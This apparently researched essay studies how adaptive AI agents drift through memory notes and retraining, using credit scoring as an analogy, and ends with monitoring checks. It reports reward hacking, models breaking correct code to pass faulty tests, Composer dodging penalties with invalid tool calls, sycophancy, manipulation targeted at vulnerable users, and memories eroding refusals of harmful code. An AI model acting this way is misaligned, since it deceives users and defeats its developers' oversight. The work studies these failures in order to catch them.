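Personal agents increasingly write notes about their users and read them in later conversations. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in two such systems. In each of 1,600 tasks, a scripted user made a doubtful claim in a first conversation. In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept the agent's notes, and asked neutral questions in a new conversation. One agent was asked for a decluttering guide for a client and told the client to catalog every item under Sentimental Archiving.

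The agent's later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where it had saved the claim, compared with 35.6 percent where it hadn't. This gap may overstate the effect of the notes, because agents probably save the claims they were already most inclined to accept. Two tests on one of the models suggest the notes matter. A strong instruction not to save such claims reduced failures to the rate in runs where the agent saved nothing. Editing the saved note also worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, although it cut failures only from about 37 to 31 percent.

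Newer models did much better. GPT-6-Sol's later answers relied on the claim in 15 percent of runs in one system and 13 percent in the other, compared with 71 and 53 percent for GPT-5.5. But a saved note still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate.

In 38.8 percent of runs, the saved note also stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. Repeated rewriting can make this worse. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed notes through several rounds of extraction and merging and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they had happened. One note turned a woman's plan to start an academy into a statement that she was building it. On questions that depended on the note, the failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with a distorted note than with a correct one. These failures are data shifts, because the agent still tries to help its user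 but works from a record that its own rewriting has corrupted.

Notes about successful work can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder solve ordinary programming problems for three rounds and summarize what had worked. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 percent with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent that its memories were for reference only raised refusals to just 66.9 percent. The agent was still writing the code that users asked for, but the notes had weakened a limit that its developers had trained into it. Whether this is goal drift depends on whether that limit counts as part of the goal.

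*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) showed how experience can mislead an agent even when the feedback is accurate. Agents solved math problems either by reasoning alone, which lost them 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which lost them 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. To make up for its larger deduction, the tool must raise the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, but by only 10 on a hard one. The agents saw a history of easy problems, where skipping the tool was usually right, and then faced hard ones.

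| Model | Used the tool on hard problems, before | After five rounds | Solved hard problems, before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to use the tool (method 1) | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to use the tool (method 2) | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

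Extra training gave the agents a better start, but they ended up slightly worse than the untrained model. The rewards had not changed, but the agents had learned from the wrong sample. Lenders make a similar mistake when they refit a score using only approved applicants.

Other agents can edit descriptions of themselves. In *MicroVerse* (2026), Ng, Joshi and colleagues placed 25 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated world with scarce water. Each had an assigned personality, from helpful to ruthless, and could revise its stated values and moral limits after enough memorable events. Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits, 27 of which were about not deceiving themselves, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

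Ng and colleagues warn that a revised self-description doesn't show that the agent's actions changed. In the stock fund tests, agents' stated goals did match their trades. But in the water world, many agents died before they had enough memories to revise their descriptions, so the revisions come only from agents that lived long enough. The prompt also asked agents to compare their old and current descriptions, which may have suggested that they ought to change.

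### Learners that gain by changing their own data

Researchers were concerned about such loops before language model agents existed. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning system would improve its score by changing its own inputs. In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first perfectly predictable in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round.

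Ordinary learners kept predicting zero. Many learners were then trained side by side, and the worst fifth were regularly replaced with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the surviving learners often made the bad prediction, although the scoring rule had not changed. The selection step rewarded learners for the easier data they had created.

The researchers also simulated a news site where showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With the selection step, predictions improved faster, but readers' interests also changed more and the audience narrowed faster, usually to a single type of reader. This is the same steering as in the coin example, where a lender forecasts better by making borrowers more predictable. The learners' goal was accuracy throughout, so it hadn't drifted. Rotating learners among several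 copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made, worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

A language model can be part of such a loop without any retraining, because it can keep revising its work in response to feedback. Pan and colleagues described this in 2024 as in-context reward hacking. The loop improves the measure the model is working toward but also causes harmful side effects.

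Later work found the problem in newer models. In *COBALT* (2026), researchers gave coding models faulty tests that the models could pass only by breaking a correct program. Even the latest models they tried often did so, and training on faulty tests helped only somewhat. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a related result in which one model repeatedly produced work for another to grade, and the grades rose while the quality fell.

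Retraining on audience approval has mixed effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, on whichever of their messages a simulated audience preferred. After training on the audience's choices and comments, Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's 56 percent of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in every thousand. Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more persuasive, but the share with misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.27 percent. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for Llama.

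These models were told to stay truthful, but their training rewarded only approval. The extra falsehoods therefore resulted partly from a flawed measure and partly from the models not following their instructions. Real people also preferred Llama's trained sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasion wasn't limited to the simulated audience.

Gao and colleagues' router is a rare case where researchers measured the strength of the feedback loop. Near the stable router, the feedback gain was 0.066, meaning that each round leaves about 6.6% of the distance to it, and less than a thousandth remains after three rounds. In a separate simulation designed to have strong feedback, the gain was 0.57, and the same reduction would take 13 rounds.

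Even weak feedback made a standard statistical check unreliable. A 95 percent confidence region computed after the first refit should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, but it contained the stable router only 85 percent of the time, and only 4 percent in the strong-feedback simulation. An operator who checked an adaptive system only once, after its first update, could therefore be confident in a wrong estimate of where it would end up.

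The router also settled on a fairly poor policy. On math questions, the slow mode averaged 0.71 points and the fast mode 0.11, yet the stable router used the slow mode only 56 percent of the time and averaged 0.45. Using it 90 percent of the time, the maximum the design allows, would have raised the average to 0.65. The router probably fell short because the fitting method penalizes large weights, which keeps the router close to its starting point but also helps the loop settle.

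### How these experiments differ from deployment

Researchers built all these settings. The table shows how long each one ran, what pushed the agent to change, and whether anyone else in the setting could respond.

| Experiment | Length | What pushed the agent | Other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues, stock fund | Up to 74 quarters, over 100,000 tokens | Emails and news written to change its goal | Prewritten messages, with praise once it drifted |
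| Menon and colleagues, stock fund | Up to about 50 quarters | The same, plus a drifting agent's transcript | Prewritten messages |
| Mao and colleagues, saved claims | Two short conversations | A user making a doubtful claim | A scripted user |
| Shao and colleagues, refunds | 100 rounds | Customer ratings | Simulated customers |
| Han and colleagues, math | Up to five rounds | The cost of the tool, and a history of easy problems | None |
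| Ng and colleagues, water world | Up to 300 time steps | Scarcity | 24 other agents |
| El and Zou, persuasion | One round of training | Training on approval alone | An audience that never learns |
| Gao and colleagues, router | 55 rounds of refitting | Nothing beyond its own data | None |

Tests with few runs can miss rare failures. If an agent went badly wrong in one run out of a hundred, a 20-run test would miss the problem about 82 percent of the time. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clean purchase record over 240 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of a little over 1 percent. A company running thousands of agents for months would regularly see failures at that rate.

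Putting agents under artificial pressure makes drift easier to study, but it makes it harder to estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. Few real fund managers get a stream of messages written to change their goals, so these tests probably exaggerate how often an ordinary agent would drift. They may understate the risk from a determined attacker, who could try many messages and keep the ones that worked. The refund case involved no hostile messages, but Shao and colleagues followed only one model and tested it every ten rounds with ten questions, so their estimate of when it collapsed is imprecise.

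Most of the experiments also leave out people who adapt to the agent. Real customers who found out that a service agent gave refunds on request would ask for more, which could speed up the failure but might also alert the company sooner.

Han and colleagues ran one test in which the other parties responded. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude, and each saw what the others had done. If enough of them colluded, the colluders' money grew by 20 percent; otherwise they lost 20 percent. Those that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore makes money on average when its chance of success is above 50 percent.

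When four colluders were enough to succeed, the untrained agents colluded 77 percent of the time, and the more effective of two training methods cut this to 36 percent. If the agents chose independently at that rate, each colluder would have about a 48 percent chance of having the three partners it needed. The training had left the group just short of the point where colluding was worthwhile, and collusion rose again over the next rounds. When the same model and training were used but success took six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged further collusion.

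## What the credit record implies for adaptive agents

The experiments on AI agents were short, and few included real people who could adapt to the agent. Credit scoring provides a much longer record, because American mortgage borrowers and lenders have responded to the same kind of score for about thirty years, with their own money at stake. Their responses are relevant to the worries that an adaptive agent's behavior may never settle and that it may move away from what its makers wanted.

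### Two arguments

The stability argument has four premises:

1. An agent's actions change the data it will later learn from.
2. The agent updates on those data, through retraining or its own notes.
3. If the feedback gain is one or more in size, repeated updating does not settle.
4. Some agents have a gain that large.

If all four are true, those agents will keep changing even when nothing else does.

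The goal argument also has four:

1. Developers reward an agent on a measure that stands in for what they want.
2. People adapt to what the agent rewards.
3. As they adapt, the measure becomes a worse guide to what the developers want.
4. The agent keeps pursuing the measure.

If these are true, the agent's behavior will move away from what its makers wanted.

Either argument can hold without the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name, and credit scoring shows why. Classic FICO's formula stayed the same for two decades while the default rate at a given score changed, so a measure can lose its meaning without any updating. In the opposite case, the coin that responds to its forecast, the builder updates the forecast every round, and the forecasts settle on values that are exactly right.

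### Stability in the credit record

In the credit data, borrowers and lenders both changed their behavior in response to scores, which supports the premise that acting on a prediction changes later data.

The premise about updating fits agents better than it fits credit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL) to retrain Composer, the model behind its programming agent. This kind of training makes behavior more likely when it earns a higher reward. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it before release. The cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, Cursor could release about 3,500 versions in the two years or so that score makers leave between refits.

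So the stability argument depends mostly on the size of the gain. On average the credit evidence is reassuring, because every estimate of the gain from loan prices was below one. But these estimates describe how borrowers respond to interest rates. People might respond more strongly to an agent, so developers need to measure the gain for each agent.

### Weekly retraining

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to settle disputes about orders. The shop wants refunds to average $10. Every week, its developers retrain the agent to offer the refund that customers' ratings favored most. Customers who have heard about generous refunds expect more, so the agent's past offers influence the ratings:

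next week's refund = 14 + g × this week's refund

Here 14 is the refund, in dollars, that would get the highest ratings if the agent had paid nothing the week before, and g is the feedback gain.

| Week | Refund if g = 0.3 | Refund if g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $17.00 | $26.00 |
| 2 | $19.10 | $45.20 |
| 3 | $19.73 | $68.24 |
| 4 | $19.92 | $95.89 |
| 5 | $19.98 | $129.07 |

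With a gain of 1.2, the refund grows by more each week. In practice it would stop at the price of the order, so a loop that doesn't settle by itself may stop at the first outside limit it reaches.

With a gain of 0.3, the agent settles at a $20 refund, twice the $10 the shop wanted. Without feedback it would have settled at $14, so $4 of the $10 error arises because ratings are an imperfect measure of a fair refund, and the other $6 comes from feedback. The developers can't see either error in the ratings, because customers now rate a $20 refund highest. For the same reason, further retraining doesn't change the offer.

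In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) analyzes retraining with the same formula. He calls the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence (14 in this example) the stable signal. He also shows that penalizing large predictions when fitting the model can counteract a strong gain. A penalty of size δ divides the right-hand side of the formula by 1 + δ, so the loop settles if the gain is smaller than 1 + δ.

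The penalty also changes where the agent settles. With a gain of 1.2, the refund settles at $23.33 under a penalty of 0.8, at exactly $10 under a penalty of 1.6, and at $6.36 under a penalty of 2.4. The shop could choose 1.6 only if it already knew that it wanted a $10 refund.

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the options but not the absolute numbers. Credit scores similarly kept ranking borrowers fairly well while the default rate at a given score changed. The ranking may be enough for a video site deciding which clip to show first, but the amount matters for a refund or a loan.

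Even the ranking can be wrong if people respond more strongly in some cases than in others. Suppose claims about late parcels follow the formula above with a gain of 0.3, and claims about damaged goods start from $12 with a gain of 0.5. Ratings from customers who expected nothing would favor a larger refund for late parcels, but the agent settles at $20 for late parcels and $24 for damaged goods. Similarly, a riskier borrower who can easily raise her credit score may overtake a safer one who can't.

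Hardt also shows how to use three successive versions of a model to estimate the gain, by dividing the second change by the first. In the table's left column, the refund rose by $7.00 and then by $2.10, which gives a gain of 0.3. In the right column, it rose by $16.00 and then by $19.20, which gives 1.2. The shop could therefore detect the runaway loop after two weeks, when the average refund was $45.

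This works only if nothing else changes. If a postal strike raised the 14 to 15 in the second week, the left column would give a gain of 0.44. Credit researchers have the same problem when house prices change.

Once the shop has estimated the gain and the stable signal, it can predict what ratings would favor after any refund it might offer. Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how people respond, then choosing a model with that response in mind. But the estimate describes only ratings, so the shop still needs other evidence of what a fair refund is.

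### Goals in the credit record

Credit scoring closely matches the starting point of the goal argument, because lenders used a score of 620 as a stand-in for repayment, much as the shop uses ratings as a stand-in for good service.

Borrowers and lenders both adapted to the credit score, but borrowers did less damage. Even if gaming caused all the extra delinquency among home buyers who had moved into a better score band, it added only about one delinquent buyer in 200. Lenders had a larger effect near a score of 620, where their lighter checks made the default rate jump.

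The score lost some of its predictive value, mostly near cutoffs and probably more when stakes were higher. Buyers who had crossed into a better band fell behind on payments more often than others with the same score, and the gap seemed to be wider where house prices had risen fastest. Across the whole scale, the score still separated risky borrowers from safe ones. The credit record therefore supports a weaker premise than the one the goal argument uses, because a measure that fails near a cutoff may still be useful elsewhere.

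Adding a second measure doesn't help if the same people control both. In the 2015 version of their paper, Rajan and colleagues report that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as lenders sold more of their loans, because lenders had stopped using information that investors couldn't see. An investor who treated the rate as the lender's own judgment of the borrower could have been misled. A developer who checks an agent's work against the agent's own statement of confidence could run into the same problem.

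Credit scoring has no close counterpart to the premise that the agent keeps pursuing the measure, because a credit score doesn't pursue anything. Fair Isaac built Classic FICO to rank people by their chance of falling seriously behind on payments, and that objective didn't change. Lenders and investors pursued the measure by continuing to make and buy loans to borrowers who scored just above 620. So credit scoring gives direct evidence about measures losing their meaning, but only an analogy for goal drift.

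Evidence that AI systems pursue a flawed measure has to come from AI systems. In a 2025 account of a failed ChatGPT update, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

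Menon and colleagues judge goal drift against an agent's standing instructions, so an agent can also move away from what its makers wanted without drifting. If a shop told its agent to keep refunds near $10, paying $20 is drift, and firmer instructions might help. If the shop told it to earn high ratings, the agent can pay the same $20 while following its instructions, and the shop needs a better measure than ratings.

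### Objections to the comparison

Agents change much faster than credit scores, which is one objection to comparing the two. Whether the loop settles depends on the gain and not on the speed, but speed determines how long people have to step in. At a gain of 0.3, the distance to the resting point falls below a thousandth of its starting value in six rounds, which takes 12 years if a company refits every two years and 30 hours if it refits every five hours. At a gain of 1.2, the distance doubles about every four rounds, so people overseeing the loop would have about eight years before it doubled in the first case and about 20 hours in the second.

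Fast retraining can also hide part of people's response to an agent. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour, but customers may need weeks to learn that an agent is generous. A developer who compared versions released a few hours apart would then measure a small gain and miss most of the eventual effect. People can also take years to respond to a credit score, as the late growth of the market in authorized-user accounts showed.

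A more serious objection is that agents can act on the measure directly, and on people. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer gave an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad reward. It also learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor now counts invalid commands as failures, and it changed the reward after its monitoring showed the problem with edits. The nearest parallel in credit is the loan officers who changed an applicant's entries and ran the score again, but they were people working around the formula.

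Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report." This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but less so when the user is pleased with the result. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

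An overseer could easily miss this, because a random check of 50 conversations would include no vulnerable user about 36 percent of the time. Credit averages also hid problems among some groups, such as people near a cutoff or with short records, but no formula searched for those people, so the credit record probably understates this risk. The experiment can't show how often it would arise with real users.

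Agents also store memories. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared how agents used tools when they had no memories, neutral memories or biased memories. Biased memories made tool use worse in every model tested, even when they were a small fraction of the memories the agent retrieved. Neutral memories did little harm.

The credit system also has memory, but it is stored outside the scoring formula, in borrowers' records and lenders' habits. The default rate at a given score could therefore change while the formula stayed the same. An agent that keeps notes has its memory inside the system, so its behavior can change without its developers releasing a new version.

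The last objection is that credit scoring had protections that many agents lack. Score makers updated slowly. Lenders' legal duties restricted what Fair Isaac could do with authorized-user accounts, and bank regulators expected lenders to validate their models every year. Repayment records came from thousands of lenders, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published loan files that let outsiders estimate the effect of lender choice before most lenders had that choice. By contrast, a company that runs an agent may hold the only record of what the agent did.

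This objection is correct, and it limits what we can conclude from the record, since effects that were modest under those conditions may not be modest without them. The protections were also incomplete, because most were in place while lenders were checking subprime borrowers less and less.

### Practical checks

The credit record suggests four checks for companies that run adaptive agents.

The jump in defaults at 620 is a reason to track calibration near thresholds. If the shop's agent pays claims up to $50 without review, staff should investigate a sample of claims from $45 to $50 and another from $51 to $55. If false claims are much more common just under the limit, customers have probably learned the limit, even though the shop's overall error rate could stay flat. Hu and colleagues also recommend that lenders look at a borrower's longer score history as well as the latest score. The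 shop could likewise look for customers whose claims have recently moved to just under the limit.

Monitoring only the error rate isn't enough to detect when a model is changing its own data. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested an error-rate alarm in simulations of this feedback, and it missed the change every time. Such feedback doesn't always raise a model's error and can even lower it. An alarm that monitored the incoming data detected all but the weakest model-driven feedback loops, but it couldn't distinguish them from outside changes.

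Companies should also log which version of an agent produced which data, including its notes and instructions as well as its model. In credit, Classic FICO loans can become riskier at a given score because lenders use VantageScore for the safer borrowers, and investors can study this only if they know which model each loan used. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a set of test cases for comparing versions and recording the probability with which the agent chose each action. Those probabilities let a developer use old data to predict how a new version would do. If the old version offered a refund in 10 percent of similar cases and the new one would do so in 40 percent, each logged refund should count four times.

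A randomized sample is worth keeping because some outcomes are otherwise never observed. Just as lenders never see how refused applicants would have repaid, an agent that stays silent never learns whether its help would have been welcome. *Proactive Service Agents* warns that rewarding accepted suggestions therefore favors moments when people accept easily over moments when they need help. Banks work around their missing outcomes with what Glowacki and colleagues call "universe tests," which provide real repayment data on what would happen if the banks relaxed their limits.

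Suppose the shop receives 10,000 claims a week and decides 500 of them at random, within limits it can afford. Staff then judge the results by something other than ratings. If 10 percent of those cases go wrong, one week's sample estimates the rate to within about 2.7 percentage points. Narrowing that to one point would take about seven weeks.

A company should start the sample when it launches the agent. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' simulations, their test for self-caused change performed noticeably worse when a model that quickly reshaped its data handled even a quarter of the cases. Once the data had settled, no change was left to detect. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a working system with a comparison group in which the shopping feature is triggered at random half the time. The live system triggered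 the feature slightly less often each month, without a significant shift in how people used the site. Randomizing is harder to justify where a wrong decision could seriously hurt someone, and a company may then have to learn from small changes in its rules instead.

Finally, companies should watch the users of a prediction as well as its subjects, because lenders who relied on credit scores and checked less did more measurable harm than borrowers who gamed them. An AI agent's users include the employees who approve its work. Choi and Kim measured lenders' care by how long they spent on each application, and a company can time its reviewers in the same way.

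The company can also adapt a test from Rajan and colleagues. They found that the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value came to explain much more of the variation in subprime interest rates, and they took this as a sign that lenders were checking less. The company can measure how well the agent's recommendation alone predicts the reviewer's decision. If it comes to predict nearly every decision, reviewers may have stopped adding their own judgment. Agreement could also rise because the agent has improved, so the company should hide the recommendation in a few randomly chosen cases and see whether reviewers still reach the decision the agent recommended.
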